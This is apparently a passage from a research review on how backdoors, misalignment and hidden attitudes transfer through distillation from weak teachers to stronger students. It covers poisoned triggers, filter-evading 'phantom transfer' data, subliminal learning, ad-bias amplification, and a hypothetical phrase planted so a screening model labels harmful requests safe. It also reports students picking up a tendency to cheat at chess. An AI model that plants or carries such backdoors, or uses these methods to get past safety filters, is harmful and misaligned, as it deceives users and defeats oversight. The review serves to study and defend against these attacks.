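Llama and Gemma students learned an appended trigger with almost no help from the teacher. The three Llama teachers had selectivity of 0.61, 0.09 and 0.19, yet the students of all three scored about 0.91. If the students had copied their teachers' backdoors, the students' scores should have differed too.

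Randomly placed triggers were harder to learn from the examples alone than appended ones. Sumit and colleagues suggest that this is because an appended trigger has the same position and surroundings in all 150 examples, which gives a consistent signal, while a randomly placed one appears in 150 different contexts. They did not test this explanation directly.

Qwen is the only family in which the student needed its teacher's help to learn an appended trigger. The Qwen student was also the smallest, so a lack of capacity may be the reason, but the families also differ in pretraining and in the size ratio between teacher and student. If capacity is the reason, a strong student should need its teacher's help even less than the Llama and Gemma students did. Nobody has tested this with a student larger than its teacher.

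### What the Qwen student needed

The researchers also trained text-only students, which learned from the teacher's written answers but not its probabilities. In Qwen with an appended trigger, these students reached a selectivity of 0.398, about three quarters of the way from the no-teacher student to the fully distilled one. They refused 62% of triggered prompts, compared with about 10% without a teacher and 95% with full distillation. In Llama with a random trigger, text-only students had a selectivity about halfway between those of the no-teacher and fully distilled students.

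This could have happened without a backdoor hidden in the teacher's text. The text-only and no-teacher students saw the same refusal sentence on the same triggered prompts. Their datasets differed only in the answers to the 2,850 clean prompts, which the teacher wrote for the text-only students and people wrote for the no-teacher students. Sumit and colleagues think the teacher's answers were easier for a model of the same family to learn. The average training loss was 0.6 to 1.0 on the teacher's text and 1.9 to 2.1 on the human answers, so the text-only students may have had more capacity left for the 150 poisoned examples.

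If that is right, a clean Qwen teacher's answers to the 2,850 clean prompts might have helped just as much. The poisoned teachers refused only 0.3% of prompts without an added string, so their ordinary answers probably contained little trace of the backdoor. The experiment included no students trained on a clean teacher's answers, so even the Qwen result doesn't prove that the student needed anything specific to the poisoned teacher beyond its 150 refusals.

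### Where in the prompt the trigger works

A backdoor can also depend on where the trigger appears in the text. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) poisoned an 80-million-parameter sentiment classifier with a three-word trigger phrase, without any distillation. When the phrase came at the end of the text in training, it worked 99.2% of the time at the end and 35.2% of the time at a random position in testing. When it came at random positions in training, it worked 64% to 70% of the time, regardless of its position in testing.

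Sumit and colleagues asked whether a student learns the trigger positions its teacher responds to or those in its own training data. Most of their teachers can't be used to answer this, because the Qwen and Llama teachers trained with an appended trigger hardly responded to it elsewhere, and neither did their students. But the Gemma teachers trained with an appended trigger also responded when it appeared inside the instruction. The table shows the share of triggered prompts refused by each of the three Gemma teachers and by its matching student.

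| Model, trained with an appended trigger | Trigger inside the instruction | Trigger at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned teachers (4B) | 44.3%, 83.6%, 89.2% | 94.1%, 99.1%, 100% |
| Distilled students (1B) | 10.5%, 13.8%, 12.9% | 84.5%, 87.5%, 87.2% |
| Students without a teacher (1B) | 11.4%, 12.4%, 12.0% | 77.1%, 77.6%, 78.6% |

The distilled students behaved like the students trained without a teacher. They responded to the trigger where their training data had placed it, even though the teacher's backdoor also worked in other positions. An auditor who tested the trigger only inside the instruction would have concluded that distillation had nearly removed the backdoor.

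Larger models may be less sensitive to the trigger's position. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) tested backdoored 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 models and found that moving the trigger made little difference and that alternative trigger words also activated the backdoors. These models learned their backdoors directly from poisoned data, not from a teacher, but they behaved much like the Gemma teachers. We therefore can't assume that a strong student's backdoor would be as narrow as a 1-billion-parameter student's.

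### How many triggered prompts the student needs

Sumit and colleagues varied the number of triggered prompts for the Qwen students. Each cell lists the students' refusal rate with the trigger first, then with the controls.

| Triggered prompts out of 3,000 | Appended string | Appended sentence | Randomly placed string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% / 0.1% | 0.0% / 0.3% | 2.4% / 2.8% |
| 60 | 7.0% / 6.3% | 32.8% / 20.0% | 7.2% / 7.9% |
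| 150 | 95.0% / 43.7% | 96.0% / 56.1% | 16.1% / 18.6% |
| 300 | 97.9% / 44.4% | 98.7% / 60.8% | 34.9% / 34.3% |

The appended string had almost no effect after 60 triggered prompts but a very strong effect after 150. Doubling that number did not make the students better at distinguishing the trigger from the controls.

The last column shows how ASR can mislead. ASR rose from 2.4% to 34.9%, but refusals on the control strings rose just as fast, so the increase doesn't show that a backdoor strengthened with exposure. Subtracting the FTR doesn't correct for this. With 300 triggered prompts, the students refused 19.7% of prompts without any added string, so ASR minus FTR was about 15 percentage points even though selectivity was close to zero.

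Because the dataset stayed the same size, the experiment can't show whether the number of triggered prompts matters or their share of the dataset. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed to install a backdoor stayed roughly constant as models and datasets grew. This held for models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters trained from scratch, and the same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. If distillation works the same way, 150 triggered prompts could be enough in a much larger dataset, where they would make up far less than 5% of the prompts.

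With no triggered prompts, selectivity was within 0.004 of zero in every family. But Sumit and colleagues counted only answers that began with the exact refusal sentence, so some of their students could have learned to refuse in other words. The same kind of test missed the backdoor in Mansurov and colleagues' students.

### The one comparison of student sizes

Sumit and colleagues used one 3-billion-parameter teacher with a randomly placed trigger to train two Llama students with LoRA, one with 1 billion parameters and one with 3 billion. ASR minus FTR was 14.0 percentage points for the larger student and 6.2 for the smaller, which suggests that the larger student learned more of the backdoor. But selectivity was −0.036 and −0.011, so neither responded to the trigger more than to the controls.

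The comparison provides little evidence about strong students because the larger student was only as large as its teacher. It also started from the teacher's pre-poisoning weights, which may help a backdoor transfer. Each result comes from a single training run. LoRA may have suppressed the backdoor in both students, since a fully fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter student of the same teacher reached a selectivity of 0.160.

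### A clean teacher with a backdoored student

A student can acquire a backdoor even when its teacher has none. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, demonstrated this with image classifiers by poisoning only the transfer data. Their students trained on a mixture of two losses:

$$L=(1-\lambda)L_{CE}+\lambda L_{KD}.$$

The first loss compares the student's prediction with the label in the dataset, which the attacker controls for the poisoned images. The second compares that prediction with the clean teacher's probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight this second loss gets.

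The researchers first tried ordinary poisoning, adding a small white patch to some images and giving them the wrong label. With $\lambda=0$, the student learned from the labels alone and its ASR on CIFAR-10 was close to 100%. As $\lambda$ approached 1, ASR fell almost to zero, because the student was trained increasingly to match the clean teacher's predictions, which the patch did not change.

They then altered images so that the clean teacher misclassified them as the target class, and added the patch to these images. The teacher's probabilities now agreed with the false labels, and ASR stayed above roughly 80% for every value of $\lambda$. Several ways of altering the images produced an ASR of 99% or more on ordinary test images that carried only the patch. The patch fooled a student trained on clean data only 3% to 4% of the time, so the student trained on the altered images had learned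 an association that the teacher never had. Other alterations worked poorly, probably because the student learned to recognize the alteration instead of the patch.

In a separate test, replacing 10% of the images in one class, or about 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, was enough to produce an attack success rate of about 75%. Varying the student's size from 3 to 11 million parameters made almost no difference, but no student was larger than the teacher.

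The attack depends on inputs that the teacher gets wrong, and a weak teacher gets more inputs wrong than a strong one. In the screening example, an attacker who could add requests to the dataset but couldn't change the small model might plant the phrase mainly in harmful requests that the small model already mislabels as safe. The large model could then learn to associate the phrase with "safe". Ma and colleagues tested only images, so this is a conjecture for language models.

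### What it means to say a teacher passed on a backdoor

Although students also learned backdoors without a teacher, the poisoned teacher caused the backdoor in the main experiments of Sumit and colleagues. The attacker controlled the teacher and some of the prompts but not the answers. The student's training data contained 150 refusals only because the poisoned teacher generated them, and a clean teacher would have answered those prompts normally. The teacher was therefore the cause even in Llama, where the strings that activated the backdoor depended on the student. A claim that a weak teacher "passed on" a backdoor could mean that the student would have been safe with a clean teacher, or that the student's backdoor responds to the same inputs as the teacher's, and these two claims need different evidence.

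To show that the teacher's backdoor caused the student's, researchers need to compare the student with one trained by a clean teacher on the same prompts. They also need to check that the trigger doesn't work on unpoisoned models. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) propose subtracting a clean model's attack success rate from the poisoned model's. They found that much of the success of triggers based on writing style or sentence structure came from something other than the planted backdoor. To show that the two backdoors are the same, researchers need to test teacher and student on the same control strings and positions. An audit would also start with this test.

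Few experiments with larger students meet either standard. *Breaking PEFT Limitations* (Zhao, Gan and colleagues, 2024) compares students trained with FAKD to students trained by LoRA alone, and the comparison is good evidence that the small teacher strengthened the backdoor. But the main results don't include the ASR of unpoisoned models, which matters most for SynAttack, whose trigger is a sentence structure. The researchers also didn't test control strings, so the larger models may have learned a broader or narrower backdoor than BERT's.

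## Can unsafe behavior pass through data that looks harmless?

A student can pick up unsafe behavior from its teacher's answers even after a filter has removed every answer that shows it. This works best when the teacher and student started as copies of the same model, which is impossible when the student is larger than the teacher. But some poisoned data can transfer unsafe behavior across model families, including to students that were probably stronger than the teacher.

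### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning when they described it in 2025. In their best-known experiment, they told a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. The student came to prefer owls too, although nothing in its training data mentioned animals. The researchers also trained students on number sequences, code and written reasoning from a misaligned teacher, meaning one that gives harmful or hostile answers, and those students became misaligned too.

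A tendency to cheat can pass to students in the same way. *Beyond Owls* used a chess environment in which a model can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the board position. The researchers altered the internal activations of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model so that it tried to cheat in nearly every game. They then trained copies of the original model to match the altered model's probabilities on 100,000 number sequences. These students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of an unaltered teacher, or of one altered at random, cheated in at most 7.3%.

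### Misalignment after filtering

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) measured how much misalignment passes through ordinary-looking text. They fine-tuned each teacher on bad answers to one narrow kind of request, such as medical advice. This made the teacher misaligned on other requests too, an effect called emergent misalignment. Each student started as a copy of its teacher from before the harmful fine-tuning, then learned from that teacher on harmless prompts. None of the models had a backdoor trigger.

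Before sequence and logit distillation, another language model removed the teacher's misaligned answers. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scored only the tokens the student chose. The table shows how often 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 students gave coherent but misaligned answers after training. Their teachers gave such answers 83.3% of the time, and the original model 6.7%.

| Training method | Trained on varied harmless prompts | Trained on mathematics problems |
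|---|---|---|
| Sequence distillation | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Logit distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |

In on-policy distillation, removing the student's own misaligned answers made no clear difference, so the student was learning from the teacher's scores on harmless answers. The student also learned this way in Fu and colleagues' backdoor experiments.

The mathematics results are harder to interpret because Askin and colleagues compare their students with the original model, not with a student that learned mathematics from a clean teacher. The rate of misaligned answers rose to 21.8% even when the teacher only supplied probabilities on reference solutions it hadn't written. But in De Muri and colleagues' experiments, students that learned mathematics from a clean teacher complied with about 20% of harmful requests, so the training itself may explain part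 of the increase. It can't easily explain rates of 58% to 72% on varied prompts.

Askin and colleagues also separated the teacher's effect from the text's by having one misaligned model write the answers and another supply the probabilities. With Qwen3 14B, a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring produced students with an average misalignment rate of about 52%, whichever model wrote the answers. A teacher misaligned on sports summaries produced rates of 13% to 16% on the same two sets of answers. Inspecting the text would therefore have revealed little about how unsafe the student would become.

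### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues explain subliminal learning by the weights that teacher and student have in common at the start. Let $\theta_0$ be those weights and $\theta_0+\Delta$ the teacher's weights after it has acquired the trait. If $\Delta$ is small, the teacher's output on a prompt $x$ has changed by about $J(x)\Delta$, where the matrix $J(x)$ records how strongly each weight affects each output. Now let a student start at $\theta_0$ and take one small training step, with learning rate $\eta$, to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Its weights change by

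$$s\approx\eta\,J(x)^{T}J(x)\,\Delta,$$

and therefore

$$\Delta\cdot s\approx\eta\,\lVert J(x)\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The student's step never points away from the teacher's weights, whatever the prompt is about. If the teacher gained its trait through a small step that lowered some loss, such as its error in imitating harmful advice, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged.

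A model with two weights shows how this works. Suppose one weight mostly affects number sequences and the other mostly affects harmful advice, and both start at zero. The teacher's training raises the second weight by 1. On a number prompt, the output is the first weight plus 0.1 times the second, so the teacher's output rises by 0.1. A student that imitates this output changes its weights in proportion to $(0.1,\ 0.01)$. Most of the change is in the first weight, but every number prompt also moves the second slightly towards harmful advice.

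In a student from another model family, the second weight might have strength −0.1 on the same prompt. To imitate the same rise in output, this student changes its weights in proportion to $(0.1,\ -0.01)$, which moves it away from harmful advice. The two models' internal connections are unrelated, so imitation can move the student either toward harmful advice or away from it.

The argument gives the direction of the student's change but not its size, and it holds only for small steps. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but many experiments create the trait with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for those cases. The system prompt pushes the teacher's internal activations in a particular direction, and fine-tuning on the teacher's data gives the student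 a closely matching one. Removing that direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the data eliminated nearly all of the transfer. Adding it to a model without the system prompt produced data that transferred the trait.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found another sign that the effect depends more on the weights than on the meaning of the data. Adding random noise to the weights of teacher and student increased transfer by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama.

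### When the student starts from different weights

Experiments with different base models mostly agree with this account. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Beyond Owls* reports a better-controlled test using letter counting, a skill that language models often lack. The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 teacher to count letters, then collected its answers to unrelated instructions. Training on these answers improved a student that started from the same model from 27.3% to 44.1% accuracy. A 30-billion-parameter Nemotron student did not improve, scoring 9.8% before training and 9.5% after. It scored a similar 9.3% when its Qwen teacher had not been trained to count letters. Direct training raised Nemotron's accuracy to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the skill.

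A small supervisor and a large student can't share a starting point in this sense because their weight matrices have different sizes. Even if the same developer trained both models on the same text, they have no common $\theta_0$ and no $\Delta$ that both could follow. The experiments with same-size copies are therefore weak evidence that a strong student would inherit a trait from number sequences.

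If the small model in the screening example had a hidden preference that never affected its labels, we would have little reason to expect the large model to acquire it. But if the labels were lenient, the large model could still learn that leniency directly from them.

### How fragile is the effect?

Subliminal learning through number sequences is unreliable even between copies of one model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the animal experiments with Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B while varying the LoRA rank (the number of rows in the matrix $A$). Transfer was generally weak at very low ranks, strongest at middle ranks and weak again at high ranks, and it disappeared with full fine-tuning.

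For a preference to transfer, the student also had to see a similar context in training and testing. In one experiment, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favorite animals before training. After rank-32 training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, the rate was 50.4% with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% with no system prompt. In the cat and eagle experiments, applying the LoRA changes only at the name "Qwen" in the system prompt recovered most of the transfer. The student's preference depended on its system prompt much as a backdoor depends on its trigger, although nobody had planted a backdoor.

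Schrodi and colleagues found that the signal is concentrated in a few "divergence tokens", where teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens. A cat-loving teacher and an owl-loving teacher might agree on almost every digit of a sequence, and the student can learn which teacher it has only from the digits where they disagree. Transfer disappeared when the researchers excluded divergence tokens from the training loss. This fits the earlier argument about hidden backdoors, since a student learns nothing about a trait from outputs that the trait doesn't affect.

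The name "LoRA artifact" fits the number experiments better than the misalignment experiments. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, but Askin and colleagues' Llama 3.1 students became heavily misaligned. Those students trained on varied written answers instead of numbers, and their teachers acquired the trait through fine-tuning instead of a system prompt. Either difference could explain the stronger effect. But Askin and colleagues also trained with LoRA, so their results don't show whether misalignment would transfer as easily with full fine-tuning.

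### Poison that crosses model families

Ordinary text can contain far more information about its author than number sequences can. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models when the prompts cover many subjects. The main evidence comes from *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026).

The researchers told a teacher model to answer a public set of 52,000 instructions briefly and with a favorable attitude towards one target: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. They then removed every answer that mentioned the target or that a language model classified as at all favorable to it. The remaining data looked like short answers to everyday questions. Students trained on it often named the target when asked for their favorite religion, leader or country. Students trained on equally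 short answers from a neutral teacher almost never did.

The next table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target after training on data from Gemma 3 12B. The "informed filter" was a language model that was given information about how the attack worked and what its target was. For paraphrasing, another model rewrote every answer.

| Target | 10% of data removed at random | Informed filter | Paraphrasing |
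|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The informed filter flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers. Each rate comes from 50 questions, so small differences between columns mean little, but the filter clearly didn't stop the attack.

These results matter for weak supervision because some students were larger or stronger than their teacher, Gemma 3 12B. GPT-4.1 is almost certainly more capable than Gemma, though OpenAI has not published its size. Two open students, OLMo 2 (13 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (14 billion), were slightly larger than Gemma. The Qwen student named Reagan in 96% of answers and Catholicism in 12%, while Qwen students of a neutral teacher named neither. An 8-billion-parameter Llama student named them in 74% and 40% of answers, so the outcome depended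 heavily on the pairing of student and target.

In another experiment, Draganov and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to write data about 30 public figures and trained Gemma 3 students with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters on it. The attack worked for more of the figures when the student was larger. The size of GPT-4.1 mini is undisclosed, so we can't tell which students were larger than their teacher.

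The one test with a much smaller teacher was less successful. The researchers altered the activations of Gemma 3 4B to give it a favorable attitude toward a target, then trained Gemma 3 12B and OLMo 2 on its answers. Even without filtering, the students named the target or something closely related to it less than 20% of the time in most settings. The researchers also changed how they created the trait, so this result doesn't show that small teachers are harmless. They call the result confusing because many of the teacher's answers openly praised the target.

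The attack also required a lot of poisoned data. Every answer in the main datasets came from the biased teacher, which is realistic for a developer who relies on one compromised teacher but not for one who mixes many sources. When the researchers added clean data, the effect depended on the share of poisoned answers, not their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. For backdoors with a fixed trigger, Souly and colleagues found that the number mattered more than the share. Adding clean data may therefore help more against a diffuse trait than against a backdoor with a fixed trigger.

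Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn similar associations in pretraining, so subtle word choices can point many of them towards the same target. Two of their results fit this idea. The attack mostly survived paraphrasing, which changes the words but keeps much of the meaning. It also worked better with open-ended prompts, which leave the teacher more choice in what to write. A Gemma student trained on 5,000 poisoned answers named the target more than half the time when the answers came from highly open-ended prompts, but less than 20% of the time when they came from moderately open-ended ones.

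If open-endedness matters this much, a supervisor that only writes "safe" or "harmful" should have little ability to pass on an unrelated attitude. The risk would be greater if a company trained a chatbot on a small model's essays and advice. Nobody has shown that unsafe behavior would spread the way these attitudes did, because the researchers measured favorable opinions, not compliance with harmful requests.

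### When the student becomes more biased than the teacher

Distillation can also spread a bias that is visible in the teacher's text. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a teacher on 10,000 examples, of which 50 (0.5%) ended with an advertisement for an invented company. The 50 poisoned examples used prompts from the ten kinds of task the student would later train on. The student then learned from the teacher's answers to 5,000 other prompts from those tasks.

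On the tasks used in distillation, the two models were similarly biased, with advertisements in 69.2% of the teacher's answers and 73.6% of the student's. On tasks that neither model had trained on, the student was far more biased than the teacher.

| Teacher → student | Teacher, unseen tasks | Student, unseen tasks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B → Gemma 2 2B | 5.6% | 33.4% | 6.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B → Qwen2 7B | 4.4% | 44.8% | 10.2 |
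| Qwen2 14B → Qwen2 7B | 1.6% | 38.0% | 23.8 |
| Qwen2 14B → Gemma 2 2B | 1.6% | 46.8% | 29.2 |

The likely reason is that the two models trained on very different mixtures. The teacher trained on 50 advertisements and 9,950 ordinary answers, which taught it that most tasks don't call for an advertisement. About 69% of the student's training answers (roughly 3,500 of 5,000) contained an advertisement, and they covered ten tasks. The student could fit this data well by learning to advertise in any answer, without learning the limits its teacher had learned.

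A second version of the attack supports this explanation. Chaudhari and colleagues put 25 advertisements into a single task, summarizing product reviews. The teacher then advertised in 69.4% of its review summaries and the student in 76.9%, but neither did so in any other task, even closely related ones. This time the student also trained on clean answers to other tasks, so it learned not to advertise in them.

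The ratios make the first attack look more variable than it was. A teacher rate of 1.6% is only 8 of 500 test answers, so a few more advertisements from the teacher would have lowered the ratio of 29.2 considerably. The students' rates, between 33% and 47%, are a better guide. The amplification doesn't depend on LoRA, because the researchers found a similar effect with full fine-tuning when they planted phishing links.

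Every student in these experiments was smaller than its teacher. The explanation doesn't depend on size, since a larger student would receive the same lopsided data. But a strong student might be better at recognizing that an advertisement doesn't belong in an unrelated answer. The data looked harmless only in that generic checks for toxic or biased language missed the poisoned examples. Anyone who read the teacher's answers would have noticed one company appearing repeatedly.

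### Does a trigger pass as easily as a trait?

A trait that is always present gives the student more to learn from than a backdoor does. In a dataset of 10,000 answers of 100 tokens each, a trait that shifts the teacher's probabilities at one token in 50 affects 20,000 of the million tokens. A backdoor might shift every token in an answer when the prompt contains its trigger, but if only 0.5% of prompts do, it affects 5,000 tokens. If none do, it affects the data only through whatever small changes it makes to ordinary answers. Mansurov and colleagues give a similar explanation for why their number sequences passed on knowledge of a benchmark but not a refusal backdoor.

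A backdoor can pass from teacher to student through data that looks harmless. *Beyond Owls* trained 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students with the same starting weights then learned from the teachers' probabilities on about 90,000 number sequences, which contained no names or French. The table shows how often each model answered in French, averaged over three teachers and their students.

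| Prompt | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Women's names from the teacher's training | 95.5% | 23.5% |
| Other women's names | 95.1% | 20.2% |
| Men's names or no name | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The students learned both the behavior and its condition, and the condition extended to names the teacher had never trained on. The shared-start argument can explain this, because imitation moves the student's weights towards all of the teacher's changed weights, including those that make the use of French depend on a name.

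The result was fragile, however. The three students' rates ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%, and fell to 1.0% or less when the researchers applied LoRA of the same rank to more parts of the models. The researchers had also kept only the half of the number sequences most characteristic of the teacher, which an ordinary developer would have no reason to do.

An informal experiment posted on a forum had a different result. The teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a backdoor that made it talk about owls, and the students were copies of the same model without the backdoor. They trained on the teacher's answers to prompts without the trigger, after a filter had removed references to owls. The students picked up the behavior weakly, but not its dependence on the trigger. They mentioned owls more often than control students did, whether or not the trigger was present, and the trigger seemed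 to lower the rate.

This is weak evidence, because the test was small and the rates varied considerably when other words replaced the trigger. The teacher also sometimes talked about owls without its trigger, so it may have passed on an ordinary trait. By contrast, the *Beyond Owls* teachers never answered in French without a woman's name. If that difference explains the two results, a backdoor that sometimes activates without its trigger is more likely to reach the student as a general habit, which would raise the student's FTR and make the problem easier to notice.

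Draganov and colleagues also planted a conditional attitude in four student models, including GPT-4.1 with Gemma 3 12B as its teacher. The students were supposed to favor Catholicism when a question mentioned Ronald Reagan. Filters had removed open references to both, but half of the 50,000 training examples contained subtle traces of them, so the students had some exposure to the trigger. All four named Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan. They also did so, less strongly, when it mentioned the United States, so they had learned a broader trigger than intended. The attack worked much less well when the researchers made Catholicism the trigger and Reagan the favored subject.

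## Will a stronger student correct poisoned labels or learn them?

A stronger student can correct many of its teacher's ordinary mistakes, but it will probably learn a backdoor if the transfer data contains enough triggered examples. Correct labels elsewhere in the data contradict ordinary mistakes but rarely contradict a rule that applies only when a trigger is present. The evidence comes from theory, experiments with unpoisoned teachers, and experiments that poisoned large models' training data directly.

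### Why a student can outperform its teacher

One explanation is that the student can already do the task. Burns and colleagues argue that a weak supervisor only has to elicit what a strong model learned in pretraining. In the screening example, the large model's pretraining data covered fraud and weapons well enough for it to recognize a harmful request. The small model's labels mainly indicate which distinction the company cares about.

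*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with students at different stages of pretraining. The supervisors were models of about 1 billion parameters that judged which replies were more harmless or more helpful. The students were 154 checkpoints of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and 317 of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, and the researchers trained only a linear layer on top of each. The earliest checkpoints, including roughly the first 15 for Pythia, did worse than their supervisors. Later checkpoints did better than their supervisors, and the gain eventually leveled off.

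Another explanation is that the teacher's mistakes are too irregular for the student to fit. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a linear teacher and a nonlinear student. Some examples contain an easy feature that both networks can learn, some contain a hard feature that only the student can learn, and some contain both. The teacher can only guess on examples with just the hard feature. But it correctly labels the examples with both, so the student can learn the hard feature from those and apply it where the teacher guessed wrong. In a simulation, a student trained on 20,000 labels from an 85.1% accurate teacher became almost perfect on new examples, while its predictions still differed from many of its training labels.

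The misfit result connects this disagreement to the student's improvement. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, credit the idea to Charikar and colleagues and write it as

$$\text{Error}_{\text{student}}\le\text{Error}_{\text{teacher}}-(\text{Misfit}-\epsilon).$$

The misfit is the average disagreement between student and teacher after training. If the remainder $\epsilon$ is small, the student beats the teacher by at least roughly the misfit. Xu and colleagues show that the remainder vanishes when the student matches an average over the teachers that could have produced it, instead of copying the quirks of one. They approximated this average by fine-tuning several copies of a weak model on different data and combining their predictions. Students trained on the combined predictions had a lower test loss than students trained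 on a single copy's predictions.

Averaging across teachers cancels the mistakes that differ between them and keeps those they share. It should therefore dilute a backdoor planted in one teacher, but not one planted in the model from which all the teachers were copied.

### Why a trigger is harder to correct

The misfit result gives no guarantee about triggered inputs, because both the errors and the misfit are averages over all inputs. A student that corrected thousands of its teacher's ordinary mistakes could have a large misfit and a much lower error than its teacher, but it would still have the full backdoor if it copied the teacher exactly whenever the trigger appeared.

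The student will learn the backdoor from the teacher's labels only if the labels on triggered inputs are consistent, the student can detect the trigger, the transfer data contains enough triggered examples, and training overrides the student's existing predictions on those examples.

Attackers aim for consistency, and most of the poisoned teachers in earlier sections showed the target behavior on at least 85% of triggered inputs. If the small screening model labels 1,000 requests about fraud and wrongly calls 200 of them safe, the labels still associate fraud with "harmful" by four to one, so the student can learn the right rule. But if 50 harmful requests contain the planted phrase and the model calls all of them safe, the labels consistently associate the phrase with "safe". Correct labels on other harmful requests don't change this, because those requests don't contain the phrase.

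Yao and colleagues derive a related limit on correction in a simplified model with a single nonlinear unit. After long training, their bound on the squared distance between the student's parameters and the correct ones approaches

$$D_\infty=\frac{7\delta G}{\mu}+\frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ sets the size of the training steps, $G$ bounds their random noise, $\mu$ measures how strongly correct labels would pull the student towards the right answer, and $\phi$ bounds the supervisor's systematic bias. Smaller steps shrink the first term but not the second. The bound describes systematic error better than it describes a backdoor, because $\phi$ is also an average over inputs. A rare trigger barely changes $\phi$, so a backdoored student could be very close to the correct parameters by this measure.

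A strong student should easily recognize the trigger. Burns and colleagues caution that their students may have avoided copying some mistakes only because they had no internal features that predict when a weak model will fail. A student doesn't need such features to notice an unusual word or phrase, and a large model may recognize a trigger based on topic or style better than its small teacher does.

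Large students can learn even irregular mistakes. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on answers to grade-school mathematics problems written by the 8-billion-parameter version. The student recovered only 7% of the performance gap between its teacher and a fully supervised student (PGR). When the researchers kept only the questions that the teacher answered consistently over ten attempts, PGR rose to 99%. The gap was less than six percentage points, so the student's accuracy rose only from 75.2% to 80.3%. A 67-billion-parameter Deepseek student with a 7-billion-parameter teacher improved from 62.4% to 71.1%.

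This filter works because a model is often inconsistent when it doesn't know the answer. A poisoned teacher might be very consistent when it sees its trigger, so the filter could keep nearly all the poisoned examples. If 0.5% of a dataset contained the trigger, and the filter removed half the clean examples but none of the triggered ones, the triggered share would rise to about 1%. Shi and colleagues found that strict filtering also removed difficult questions the student needed. They had the improved student answer the discarded questions and added its most consistent answers to the training data, which raised the Llama student's accuracy to 81.5%. If that student had learned the backdoor in the first round, its new answers could contain it too.

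Of the conditions for a backdoor to transfer, having enough triggered examples is the least likely to be met, because attackers usually choose rare triggers. When the data does contain the trigger, whether the student learns the poisoned labels depends on how strongly it resists them.

### Can safety training or early stopping protect the student?

A student that has already learned to reject harmful requests starts with evidence against the planted labels. A simplified calculation shows how much this might help. Suppose the student's log-odds that a harmful request is harmful are $a$, and the only thing training can change is a weight $w$ that the trigger adds in favor of "safe". The probability that the student still gives to "harmful" on a triggered request is $\sigma(a-w)$, where $\sigma$ converts log-odds into a probability. With hard labels, this is also the gradient pushing $w$ up.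 If a share $r$ of the examples contains the trigger and the learning rate is $\eta$, the number of steps before the student becomes undecided is

$$t=\frac{1}{\eta r}\int_0^a\frac{dw}{\sigma(a-w)}=\frac{a+1-\exp(-a)}{\eta r}.$$

The next table uses $\eta=1$.

| Student's initial confidence in "harmful" | Steps at 0.5% exposure | Steps at 5% exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 98% ($a=4$) | about 1,000 | about 100 |
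| 99.97% ($a=8$) | about 1,800 | about 180 |

The more confident student starts out about fifty times less likely to call the request safe, but it needs only 80% more training to learn the backdoor. Real training changes millions of weights at once, so the step counts have no practical meaning, but the example shows why prior safety training may delay a backdoor without preventing it. We can't estimate the length of that delay from the experiments of Burns and colleagues, because their students were pretrained models without safety training.

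Early stopping might end training before the student has learned the trigger. In a simulation by Oh and colleagues with 20,000 labels, the student's accuracy fell back to about the teacher's level when training continued. The student had learned the useful features quickly. After that, the examples where it still disagreed with the teacher's labels were mostly ones the teacher had mislabeled, so those examples increasingly determined what it learned. The researchers observed this decline but did not prove that it must happen.

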